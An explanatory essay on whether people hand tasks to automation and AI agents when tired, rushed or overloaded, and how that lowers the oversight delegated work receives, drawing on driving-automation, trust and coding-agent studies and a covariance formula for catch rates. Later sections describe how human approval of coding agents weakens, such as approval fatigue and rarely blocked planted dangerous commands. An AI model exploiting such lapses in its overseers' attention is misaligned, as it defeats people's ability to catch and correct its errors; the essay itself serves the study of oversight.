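# Why people hand tasks to AI when their own oversight is weakest

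## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Human oversight of automation means having a person watch or check a machine's work closely enough to notice and correct its errors. Drivers do this when they watch the road while the car steers itself, doctors do it when they check a scan that software has read first, and programmers do it when they review code that an AI system wrote. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk AI systems. People can often decide when to use the machine, and they may use it most readily when they are tired, drunk, rushed or overloaded. If they also check its work less well at those times, the machine gets less oversight than tests on alert people would suggest.

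In an invented example, a software engineer has been at her desk for ten hours and has one change left to make to a billing program. She would have written it herself in the morning, but now she asks an AI agent, a program that can edit and run code on its own, to do it. The agent returns four hundred changed lines. She reads the first hundred carefully, skims the rest, sees that the automatic tests pass and approves the change. She misses an error in the lines she skimmed, where the agent rounded refunds in the wrong direction.

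The engineer delegated when she let an automated system do a task that she would otherwise have done. Her reading of the code was oversight, though minimal. Her employer's rule that an engineer must approve every change makes her the human fallback, meaning the person the design relies on to step in when the system fails. She was in a strained state, meaning tired, impaired by alcohol or drugs, hurried or overloaded. The catch rate is the probability that a person notices and corrects an error the system made. The refund bug is an escaped error because she did not catch it.

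We can't tell from this story whether the hour was to blame, because it lacks two comparisons. She may also hand over most of her work at nine in the morning, and the rounding bug may have been so subtle that she would have missed it even on her best day.

### Three claims in one

The worry behind the case breaks into three parts:

(a) Strained people delegate more than they would if they were rested, sober and unhurried.

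(b) Strained people check less well, so their catch rate falls.

(c) The people who design and test oversight schemes proceed as if neither of these things were true.

Strained people could delegate more and still check as well as ever. Someone who knows she is tired may slow down and read everything twice, in which case relying on the agent in the evening doesn't weaken her oversight. Strained people could also check badly but delegate no more than usual. Tests on alert people would then still overstate how well the scheme works, because tired people check some of the delegated work anyway, but the error would be smaller than if they also delegated more. The harm comes from the drop in catch rate, and extra delegation raises the share of delegated tasks affected by it.

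There is at least a plausible motive for people to delegate more under strain. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, suggest that a person may hand work to a system she trusts less when limited time, fatigue or lack of expertise makes the work hard to do alone. They offer this as a premise for future experiments and have not tested it.

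We have reason to expect worse checking from people who are tired or rushed, because they may lack some of what checking requires. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce risk. They define self-control as the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through with it, which a person can lose through severe sleep deprivation or the influence of substances, for example. They expect exhaustion to weaken knowledge, self-control and intention. They say time pressure weakens knowledge and, in extreme cases, also removes the power to act, as when the overseer has only a split second to override the system. Their analysis is conceptual, so it doesn't estimate how far the share of errors people catch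 falls, and it can't rule out that tired people compensate by trying harder.

We can find out whether designers ignore strain by reading their documents and test protocols. The relevant details are who took part in the trials, what state they were in, and whether they decided when to use the system or the experimenter switched it on for them. A scheme tested only on rested volunteers with assigned automation would count as evidence for (c). A scheme whose designers measured the catch rate at the end of a night shift, on work the staff had chosen to hand over, would count as evidence against it.

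### What the driving levels require of the person

The most explicit terms for what a design requires of its human fallback come from driving automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineers' association's standard reference, sorts automation into six levels, three of which matter here. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person need not watch but must be able to take over on request. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures within set conditions, so it needs no human fallback there. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

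A person's tiredness or drunkenness therefore affects safety at Levels 2 and 3, but not at Level 4 as long as the system stays engaged. Level 3 doesn't require the person to keep watching, but it does require what SAE International calls "receptivity". SAE compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having listened for it, which a sleeping or very drunk person may fail to do. At Levels 2 and 3, the driver also decides whether to engage the system, so the person whose fitness is in doubt is the one who chooses to delegate.

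The taxonomy defines each level by the role that designers expect the person to play, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who neglects the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver, and Level 3 "assumes" that a user who is ready to take over is available. Treating this as proof of (c) would be unfair, because the document describes roles rather than setting requirements, and it mentions monitoring the user as a countermeasure to misuse at Levels 2 and 3. A carmaker or regulator would be mistaken to treat the expected role as a prediction of behavior.

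Rested people also fail at oversight, and researchers have two established terms for how this happens. One is automation bias, which means following a system's wrong advice or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The person relies on the system's output instead of checking for themselves.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Some reduction in checking is reasonable when a system seldom errs, so only an excessive reduction counts as complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, reports that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

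That finding links complacency to overload, which is one of the strained states, but it does not extend to tiredness or alcohol. General evidence that people over-rely on machines does not support (b) either, because (b) requires a comparison between strained and unstrained people doing the same checking.

### Selection effect and effect of use

If a survey found that drivers who use automation are drowsier than drivers who do not, the result would fit at least three explanations. First, drowsy drivers may be more likely to switch the automation on. This would be a selection effect, in which strained states make delegation more likely, so delegated tasks are not a fair sample of all tasks. Second, the drivers may have set out alert and grown drowsy after watching a car steer itself for an hour. This would be an effect of use, meaning a change in attention or alertness caused by using automation.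 Third, long empty motorways may both tire drivers and suit the automation.

Whether drowsy drivers seek out automation or automation makes drivers drowsy affects which safeguards would work. A test of alertness before the system engages would catch many drivers who were already drowsy, but it would miss those who became drowsy while using the system.

Studies of AI have the same ambiguity. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people played a negotiation game in which an AI could advise them, coach them or bargain on their behalf. Participants who preferred AI help reported 25% higher mental effort than those who preferred to play alone. The paper takes this to mean that people who found the game demanding were more likely to seek help, which may well be right. But participants rated their effort after the game, so dealing with the AI could have added to it. Some people may also both find games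 tiring and like having help.

An effect of use is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can decide when people use the automation. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) had 59 people complete two simulated drives of about 48 minutes each, in random order. In one they drove manually, and in the other they monitored a self-driving car with their hands on the wheel. The experimenters counted slow rolling eye movements, a sign that a person is falling asleep. These averaged 14.5 in the self-driving condition and 5.0 in the manual one in the first study, 6.9 and 0.8 in a replication, and 5.8 and 0.8 in a third study, in which participants listened to music of their choice. Participants also rated themselves sleepier after supervising. In the two studies without music, they had more than twice as many lapses on a reaction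 test after supervising as after driving manually, but this difference disappeared in the study with music.

Nobody in these experiments chose the automation, so selection cannot explain the result, and the result cannot show whether sleepy drivers choose automation. The experiments also did not measure how often drivers catch the automation's failures, since the drivers never had to take over from the car.

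As the word "unmasks" in the title suggests, supervising automation may bring out tiredness that was already there. The participants kept their ordinary schedules and slept about six hours a night. In the replication, those who habitually slept less had more of the eye movements while supervising, but no such link appeared while they drove manually. The first study showed a similar but statistically weak trend, and the music study showed none. If the pattern is real, short sleepers who turn to automation because they are tired are also the people it makes sleepiest. Only one of the three studies showed the link clearly, so the support for this is thin.

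Building on earlier findings that compulsory full automation induces "passive fatigue" with a loss of alertness, Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, studied automation that drivers started themselves, which is closer to a real car. But drivers who choose automation may already differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups afterwards would no longer isolate what the automation did to its users.

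### Designs that tell the two apart

The easiest way to improve on a survey is to measure the person's state before the choice. A sleepiness rating, a breath test or a count of hours awake, taken just before a driver or an engineer decides, cannot be a result of the automation they are about to use, though it can reflect automation they used earlier. If tired people then delegate more, the order of events fits selection. It does not prove that tiredness caused the choice, because an empty motorway or a backlog of dull tasks could have caused both.

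Randomly assigning automation, as in the simulator drives above, isolates the effect of using it. But because participants don't choose whether to use it, such trials can't show when people delegate, which is what (a) is about.

Randomly assigning strain is the strongest test of both (a) and (b), but each needs a different experiment. To test delegation, experimenters can keep half the participants awake overnight, or impose a deadline on half of them, and leave everyone free to delegate. If the strained half delegates more, strain caused it. To test checking, experimenters can give everyone the same automated work with planted errors and compare how many errors each half catches. Combining the experiments is risky because, if participants choose what to delegate and only delegated tasks are compared, the strained half may have delegated easier tasks, or its careless members may have delegated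 the most. The result would still show how well delegated work is overseen under strain, which is what a hospital or a carmaker wants to know, but not how strain affects a given person's checking. Ethics also limit the method, since experimenters cannot randomly assign people to drive drunk on public roads.

The remaining design tracks the same person over time. Some people are both chronically tired and fond of automation, which would look like an effect of tiredness in a comparison between people. Comparing each person with herself removes this problem. Chiatti and colleagues did this for trust rather than tiredness. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science students in Milan, each answered questions about seven short videos, saw an AI's answer and rated their trust in it from 0 to 4. They then said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI, use it and verify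 the output, or delegate fully. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their individual ratings. When someone's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high. A one-point difference in average trust between people went with odds about 80 times as high, and a study that didn't separate the two comparisons would have blended these figures.

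The same subtraction works for tiredness, provided the study recorded it. Researchers can subtract a person's mean tiredness rating from her rating on one occasion and check whether she delegates more when the result is positive. In the Milan data, willingness to delegate rose during the session, with the odds increasing by a factor of 1.22 with each task, or about 3.3 from the first task to the seventh. Growing fatigue would produce this rise, but so would practice or growing comfort with the AI, and the researchers say that their design cannot separate these explanations. Fatigue seems less likely because they expected the session to last only about fifteen minutes. The participants were also stating an intention about a future task, not actually delegating one.

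Chiatti and colleagues' proposed next study, which nobody has run yet, would let students delegate parts of a live task to an AI and log what they hand over, what they inspect and when they take back control. The experimenters would vary time pressure by changing how many questions students must finish in the time available, and could plant wrong answers in the AI's output. The study would test how people both delegate and check when rushed. Asking students to rate their sleepiness before each hand-over would begin to extend it to tired people.

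## Why would a tired, rushed or overloaded person hand over more?

The engineer who gave her last change of the day to an AI agent may have wanted to save effort, or she may have doubted that she could still write the code well. Someone saving effort will hand over tedious work even when it is easy, while someone who doubts herself will mostly hand over what she finds difficult. She may also have used the agent because every colleague she could have asked had gone home, in which case her tiredness may have had little effect on her decision.

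### Saving effort

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for physical actions that make a task less mentally demanding. Risko and Gilbert's review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives the examples of tilting your head to make out a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. Asking an AI to write code offloads much more of the mental work. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the choice as a comparison in which people should use a tool when doing the task in their heads would be more demanding than using the tool.

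Tiredness probably makes thinking harder, but explaining a task to an AI and reading its answer also take thought. A tired person has more reason to delegate only if tiredness adds more to the effort of doing the work than to the effort of handing it over. That seems likely for a long change to a billing program and less likely for a two-line email.

People hand over part of a demanding task when they can. In *Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), students tracked moving circles on a screen. Six of nineteen circles lit up as targets, then all of them turned the same gray and moved for eleven seconds. The students chose beforehand how many targets to track. They gained a point for each target they identified and lost a point for each mistake. In the first experiment, 26 students chose 3.42 targets on average when working alone and 2.68 when a computer would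 track the rest. Another 26 students, who knew that the computer never made mistakes, behaved similarly. The task was hard for everyone, so these experiments can't show whether people hand over more as the load rises.

It is odd that the second group kept any targets, since the computer's points counted toward a joint score. Perhaps they didn't want to sit idle, or felt that they owed the experimenter some work. *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm* (Wahn and Schmitz, 2024) followed this up with 78 students, who could work on a paper puzzle whenever they gave the computer all six targets. The students were more willing to offload when they had the puzzle to do, even if it paid nothing extra, and when they knew how reliable the computer was. I expect overload to make people hand over whole tasks more than tiredness does, because an overloaded person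 always has something else to do and a tired person may not, but neither study compared the two. Handing over tasks when overloaded can be sensible, and some designers deliberately have automation take over at that point.

A rushed person wants to save time, and people often misjudge how much time AI will save. Yu and colleagues asked 401 US adults to predict how long 24 short tasks would take, such as naming ten Olympic medalists or summarizing an article. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with the chatbot GPT-4o. People expected AI to save an average of 68.5 seconds per task. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks, but completion times did not differ overall. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) likewise reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks.

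Yet the people who used AI rated the work 0.61 points less effortful on a seven-point scale. A tired person would therefore get some relief from delegating, but a rushed person might save no time by handing over a small task. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current systems may save more time than it did.

### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

John Lee and Neville Moray proposed in 1994 that operators turn to automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the job by hand. If they are right, strain that lowers a person's confidence in her own ability can make her delegate more, even if her trust in the machine stays the same.

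Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments on when people choose to use automation. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse under a lighter and a heavier workload. Those with high trust in the automation and low confidence in themselves used it more, but the heavier workload made no difference. The heavier workload hadn't lowered their self-confidence, so the result is compatible with Lee and Moray's account. In the second experiment, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third, which used the same task, automation use was influenced by how heavy the workload felt and by changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence. Two people facing the same deadline may therefore delegate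 differently.

Research on simpler aids also suggests that people's beliefs affect how much they hand over. *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* summarizes earlier evidence that adults offload according to how hard they believe a task is and how good they think they are at it, even when they are wrong. One experiment described in the review *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* adjusted a visual task so that everyone performed it equally accurately. People's confidence in that task still correlated with their use of reminders in a separate memory task. A general feeling of performing poorly could therefore lead someone to hand over work that she would have done well.

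The weakest part of this explanation is the assumption that strain lowers self-confidence. The heavier workload in Patton's study did not lower it, and some studies of sleep loss have found that confidence rises with fatigue. Low confidence can also make people reluctant to use AI. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a participant who felt uncomfortable asking AI to do a task because they didn't know how to do it themselves. They used AI anyway and reported high mental load and very low confidence in the result. This is only one person, but the discomfort makes sense because it is hard to check work you could not have done yourself.

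Some people also have a lasting tendency to leave decisions to others, known as "buckpassing". In *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 810 people tried to distinguish food facts from myths, with AI suggestions available. Those with a stronger buckpassing tendency were more likely to seek and rely on the suggestions, and they spent less time reading the AI's explanations. That combination would weaken oversight. But a correlation with a lasting habit doesn't show whether a bad night's sleep would make someone behave the same way.

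### How an overloaded boss loses control

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how a boss can keep the right to decide, called formal authority, but lose effective control over decisions, called real authority. In its model, a boss and a subordinate must choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates them. Some projects are so bad that picking one without investigating is worse than doing nothing.

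The boss decides how much effort to put into learning what the projects are worth, and E is the probability that she succeeds. The subordinate succeeds with probability e. If the boss knows, she picks her favorite project, which earns her B. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favorite, which earns her αB on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when their interests agree more closely. She approves his proposal because αB is better than nothing and she has no basis for choosing anything else. If neither of them knows, they do nothing and she earns nothing. With g(E) as the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

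E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

Learning about the projects therefore gains her B − eαB, the difference between getting her own favorite and leaving the choice to him. She puts in effort until the burden of a little more would outweigh the benefit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 100, α is 0.8, e is 0.9 and g(E) is 20E². Her best choice of E is then 0.7, and she approves the subordinate's proposal without knowing its worth 27% of the time. If overload doubles the burden of her effort to 40E² and he works as hard as before, E falls to 0.35 and she approves blindly 58.5% of the time. The average value of the outcome to her, before counting her effort, drops from about 92 to about 82. Her formal authority stays the same on an organization chart because she still signs off on everything.

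Urgency has a similar effect because it leaves the boss too little time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then usually have to approve it.

The engineer who read the first hundred lines carefully and then approved all four hundred fits this description. With an AI in the subordinate's place, α would mostly reflect the quality of its proposals, and skimming could be reasonable if the agent is usually right. But the model covers how closely she examines a proposal, not whether she would ask for one, so it gives more reason to expect worse checking under strain than extra delegation. In the model, the subordinate also works harder when the boss is less likely to overrule him, which makes up for some of her inattention. That effect doesn't carry over to software, because a coding agent has no such reason to try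 harder when its user is tired.

### Misjudging one's own fitness

People deciding whether to delegate need some idea of how well they are functioning, and tiredness can distort it. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 service members who searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats in four sessions while staying awake for more than 24 hours. In one session they were alert and worked without help. In the other three, an imperfect automated aid marked possible targets. As they grew more tired, their accuracy with the aid stayed stable, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right.

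Their trust in the aid also fell. By Lee and Moray's reasoning, that should make tired people delegate less. I don't put much weight on this drop, because by the later sessions the participants had also seen more of the aid's false alarms, which alone could have lowered their trust. They also couldn't choose whether to use the aid, so the study doesn't show what they would have chosen.

Poor self-judgment could lead people to hand over more or less. A tired man who overrates himself may drive home manually. Another may realize he is too tired to drive but believe he can still watch the road, and so let a Level 2 system steer even though he would be poor at taking over if needed. Alcohol may well have similar effects, but the sonar study tested only lack of sleep.

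### Help at midnight

Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, quotes the researcher Steven Shaw describing AI as "an ever-available cognitive partner". People who work late are often tired, but they also have fewer colleagues available to ask, so they might delegate more to AI at night even if tiredness did not affect their choice. If so, a well-rested night-shift worker would delegate as much as a tired one. Much of the delegated work would still reach people when they are too tired to oversee it well, but a colleague on call might reduce this problem.

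That remedy works only if people would rather ask the colleague. Yu and colleagues also asked people about getting help from another participant, described as highly intelligent. People expected this to save only about 17 seconds per task, a quarter of the time they expected AI to save, and they preferred AI's help. These findings may not apply to a colleague who knows the billing program, because the helper was a stranger and the choices were hypothetical and involved short tasks.

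### Reasons to keep the task

Delegating takes work. In Yu and colleagues' study, people copied 18.5% of their prompts straight from the task instructions, which made the task feel slightly easier but not significantly faster to complete. On one logic puzzle, people with AI took almost two minutes longer than people working alone, and they spent much of their time reading GPT-4o's wordy answers. Delegating takes more work for someone who has never used a coding agent, since she must also install it and learn what it can do. She is unlikely to start at the end of a ten-hour day, so I expect strain to increase delegation mainly among people who already use the tool.

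Many people also want to keep some control. In Chiatti and colleagues' study of video questions, participants said they would delegate fully in only 48 of 392 cases. They preferred to use the AI and verify its output in 230 cases and to reject it in the remaining 114. Even when they gave the AI the highest trust rating, they chose verification more often than full delegation (37 cases to 27). But these were only intentions, and people with a deadline may be less careful than they intend.

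Responsibility is another reason to hold on to a task. *When AI works, employees worry* argues that employees who hand work to AI usually remain accountable for the result, so they may keep worrying while the AI works. Doing a task with serious consequences oneself may be less stressful. The compensatory control model in psychology holds that a strained person may also respond by trying harder at the main task.

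### When experimenters add the pressure

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether time pressure makes people rely on AI more. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others.

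In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people with access to the chatbot used it on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with access scored 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also almost 12 percentage points more confident in their answers than people without access.

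The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave had expected this to increase reliance on the chatbot, but it did not. The rushed participants used it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those without a time limit. When they consulted it, they followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the others.

The time limit did put people under strain. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 32.6% of the rushed participants answered correctly, compared with 46.9% of the others. Participants who used the chatbot once or never also did worse under the limit, scoring 34.0% instead of 51.5%. Shaw and Nave interpret this as people falling back on intuition, going with their own first guess instead of thinking the puzzle through.

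This is the best evidence against the idea that rushed people automatically turn to AI, but it may not extend far beyond short tasks, because typing a question and reading the answer uses up much of a 30-second limit. The engineer, by contrast, can give her agent a task in a minute and do something else while it works. Time pressure should increase delegation mainly when handing over a task is quicker than doing it. An older experiment that Wahn and colleagues describe fits this explanation. People could turn a knob to rotate a picture instead of rotating it in their heads, and they used the knob less when told to focus on speed than on accuracy. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites earlier work in which time pressure sometimes raised and sometimes lowered reliance on AI advice, depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

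Even in 2025 and 2026, experiments that put people under strain and then let them choose whether to delegate are rare. Chiatti and colleagues cite a survey that found delegation in only a small fraction of the human-AI interactions it reviewed. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) notes that much of the earlier work recorded what people said they would prefer, such as delegating difficult tasks, rather than what they did. Patton varied workload, Shaw and Nave varied time, and both studies gave participants a real choice. There is less evidence on tiredness. Smith and colleagues' participants had no choice about the aid, and the main study that offered one is Neubauer and colleagues' simulator study of drivers.

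## How much does the clustering lower the oversight that delegated tasks get?

Even if experiments showed that strained people delegate more and check less well, a hospital or a software company would still need to know how many extra errors its staff would miss as a result. That depends on how much delegated tasks cluster at the times when checking is worst.

### The formula

Let c be a person's catch rate given her state when a task comes up, and let d be the probability that she delegates that task. Both vary with her state. E[c] is the average of c over all her tasks, including those she does herself, for which c is how well she would have checked the system's work. E[d] is the average of d, or the share of her tasks that she delegates.

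E[c] gives every task the same weight. The average for delegated tasks has to weight each task by the probability that she delegates it:

average catch rate on delegated tasks = E[c·d] / E[d]

The covariance of c and d, written Cov(c, d), measures whether they rise and fall together. It equals E[c·d] − E[c]·E[d]. Substituting this into the first formula gives

average catch rate on delegated tasks = E[c] + Cov(c, d) / E[d]

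If she chose at random which tasks to delegate, the covariance would be zero and delegated tasks would get the same oversight as any others. The covariance is negative if she delegates most when her catch rate is low, so the average catch rate on delegated tasks falls below E[c].

Survey statisticians have the same problem when people who answer a questionnaire differ from those who don't. Bethlehem's *Working with Response Probabilities* gives a formula of this form for the resulting bias, with the probability of responding in place of d.

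### A worked example

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the engineer with the billing program has 100 tasks. She is alert for 80 of them, when she catches 90% of errors and delegates 20% of the tasks, or 16. She is strained for the other 20, when she catches 40% of errors and delegates 80% of the tasks, also 16. Half of the tasks she delegates therefore come from the fifth that she faces while strained.

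Her average catch rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 over all 100 tasks and (16 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.4) / 32 = 0.65 over the 32 she delegates. If the agent errs equally often on every task, the share of errors she misses rises from 20% to 35%.

The formula gives the same result. E[d] is 0.32, and E[c·d] is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.208, so the covariance is 0.208 − 0.80 × 0.32 = −0.048. Dividing by E[d] gives −0.15, which lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.65.

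A trial on alert volunteers would have estimated the catch rate at 0.90, which is 25 points too high. Ten of those points come from ignoring the hours when she is strained, and her employer could correct for them by testing her throughout the day. The other 15 come from the clustering, and the employer would still miss them if it averaged the test results over all her tasks. She may still have been right to delegate, since she might have made more mistakes doing the evening's work herself.

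### When the gap closes or reverses

With only two states, the covariance simplifies to

Cov(c, d) = p(1 − p) × (strained c − alert c) × (strained d − alert d)

where p is the share of tasks that come up under strain. In the example this is 0.16 × (−0.5) × 0.6 = −0.048. Because the formula multiplies the two differences, the gap disappears if either of them is zero. The figures in this table are all illustrative, and p is 0.2 throughout.

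| Case | Catch rate, alert / strained | Delegation, alert / strained | Average catch rate, all tasks | Average catch rate, delegated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.90 / 0.40 | 20% / 80% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Equal delegation | 0.90 / 0.40 | 32% / 32% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Equal catch rates | 0.80 / 0.80 | 20% / 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Better checking under strain | 0.90 / 0.95 | 20% / 80% | 0.91 | 0.925 |
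| Milder drop in catch rate | 0.83 / 0.72 | 20% / 80% | 0.81 | 0.775 |
| Delegates only when strained | 0.90 / 0.40 | 0% / 60% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Someone who knows she is tired and reads everything twice might fit the fourth row, where delegated tasks get slightly more oversight than average.

The original example assumes a very steep fall in the catch rate. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The fifth row uses a fall of that size, which shrinks the gap from 15 points to about 3. Those radiologists were reading scans themselves, though, so their figures don't measure how much worse tired people get at checking a machine.

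Delegating less often does not by itself raise the average oversight of delegated work. If the engineer cut both of her delegation rates tenfold, to 2% and 8%, half of her delegated work would still come from strained hours and the average would stay at 0.65. The average depends on how many times more likely she is to delegate when strained than when alert. In the last row she never delegates while alert, so all her delegated work gets her worst checking.

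The gap also depends on how often she is strained. If the other figures stay as they were in the original example, the gap is widest, at about 17 points, when a third of her tasks come up while she is strained. If she is strained all the time, there is no gap, but she catches only 40% of errors whichever tasks she delegates.

The original figures could also arise in a team where nobody is tired. Suppose careful engineers handle 80% of the tasks, catch 90% of errors and delegate 20% of their work, while a careless colleague handles the other tasks, catches 40% of errors and delegates 80% of his work. The catch rate for the team's delegated work would again be 0.65, but more sleep would not raise it.

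### Adding an effect of use

So far c has been the catch rate a person brings to the task, before the automation has had any effect on her. A formula from evolutionary biology shows how to add that effect. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. With the catch rate as the trait and delegation in place of reproductive success, the formula becomes

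average catch rate on delegated tasks = E[c] + Cov(c, d) / E[d] + E[d·u] / E[d]

The term u is the change in catch rate caused by using the system, so it is negative if use makes people less attentive. Suppose use lowers the engineer's catch rate by 5 percentage points when she is alert and 15 when she is strained. Half of her delegated tasks fall in each state, so the average loss is 10 points and her catch rate falls from 0.65 to 0.55. Together, the clustering and the effect of use have reduced it by 25 points.

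Leaving the evening's tasks until morning, or giving them to a rested colleague, reduces the clustering. Shorter supervision sessions reduce the effect of use, but they would do little for an engineer who was exhausted before she opened the program. Reducing the clustering may also reduce the loss from use. If she delegated 32% of her tasks in each state, the 15-point loss would disappear, and the average loss from use would drop from 10 points to 7 because she would delegate fewer tasks in the hours when use weakens her oversight most. Her catch rate would then be 0.73.

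Using a coding agent probably weakens people's oversight of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test on 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one ordinary request replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% blocked it. The figure was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. All the testers had to use the agent, so a choice to delegate when tired can't explain the fall. But testers who reached 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start, so fatigue may account for only part of it.

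Frank stresses that the second part of the equation covers every change that selection does not explain. An analyst who subtracted the loss from clustering and attributed the rest to automation would wrongly include any loss caused by a noisier office or a harder batch of work.

### When the tasks are also harder or more urgent

If tired people hand over their hardest tasks, the system probably makes more errors on the work they check worst. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the arithmetic for software flaws. Let e be the probability that the system makes an error on a task, and let m be the person's miss rate, which is 1 − c. Averaging over delegated tasks only,

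escaped errors per delegated task = E[e] × E[m] + Cov(e, m)

In an illustrative case, the engineer delegates equal numbers of tasks when alert and when strained. Her agent errs on 10% of the tasks she delegates when alert, and she misses 10% of those errors. It errs on 30% of the tasks she delegates when strained, and she misses 60% of those errors. She therefore misses 95 errors per thousand delegated tasks, because (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.095. Multiplying the average error rate of 20% by her average miss rate of 35% would give 70. She catches 52.5% of the agent's errors, although her average catch rate across delegated tasks is still 65%.

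The correlation can also reduce uncaught errors, because people who delegate to save effort may hand over dull, easy work when they are tired. If the agent erred on 10% of the tasks people delegated when strained and 30% of those they delegated when alert, only 45 errors per thousand would go uncaught.

Makers and checkers can fail on the same tasks even when nobody is tired. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. This happened because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, a second reviewer who is tired at the same hour as the first adds less protection than you would expect from multiplying their miss rates.

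Difficulty can also make the effect of strain look larger than it is. Suppose that even a rested engineer would catch only 60% of the errors in the evening's tasks, because those tasks are harder. Then strain explains only 20 points of the 50-point fall, and keeping her rested would raise the average on delegated tasks from 0.65 to 0.75, well short of 0.90. Urgency can mislead in the same way, since a deadline cuts checking time for rested and tired people alike. Urgent work may also take effect before anyone can correct it, so that each missed error does more harm.

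### What usage logs leave out

An organization that wants only the catch rate on delegated tasks could measure it directly by planting harmless errors at random in the work that staff delegate, at the hours when they delegate it, and counting how many the staff catch. Random placement matters because test results predict performance in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use, as *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains for software reliability.

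The organization would need more data to find out why the rate is low, and so which remedy to choose. It would need to know how often staff are strained. For both strained and unstrained periods, it would also need to know how often staff delegate, how well they catch errors before and after a stretch of using the system, and the system's error rate on the tasks they delegate.

Usage logs supply little of the data needed to answer this. A log of delegated tasks omits the ones people kept, so it can't show what share of their work tired people handed over. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, describe the same obstacle in surveys, where the covariance is hard to estimate because nonrespondents supply no data. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) calculates that survey responses from about 2.3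 million potential US voters estimated Donald Trump's vote share no more accurately than a simple random sample of about 400 would have.

Logs also rarely record the person's state. The time of day is a poor substitute, because ten at night can be the end of one person's day and the start of another's shift.

Approval logs also can't show how many errors people catch. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which would be fine if nearly all the commands were safe. Only the test with the planted command showed how rarely people stop a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, and suggests that experienced users may be monitoring it actively. That may well be true, but a count of interruptions leaves out the errors that nobody noticed.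 The same analysis found some human involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The difference would be worrying if agents err more on complex tasks, but involvement can range from close reading to a reflexive click.

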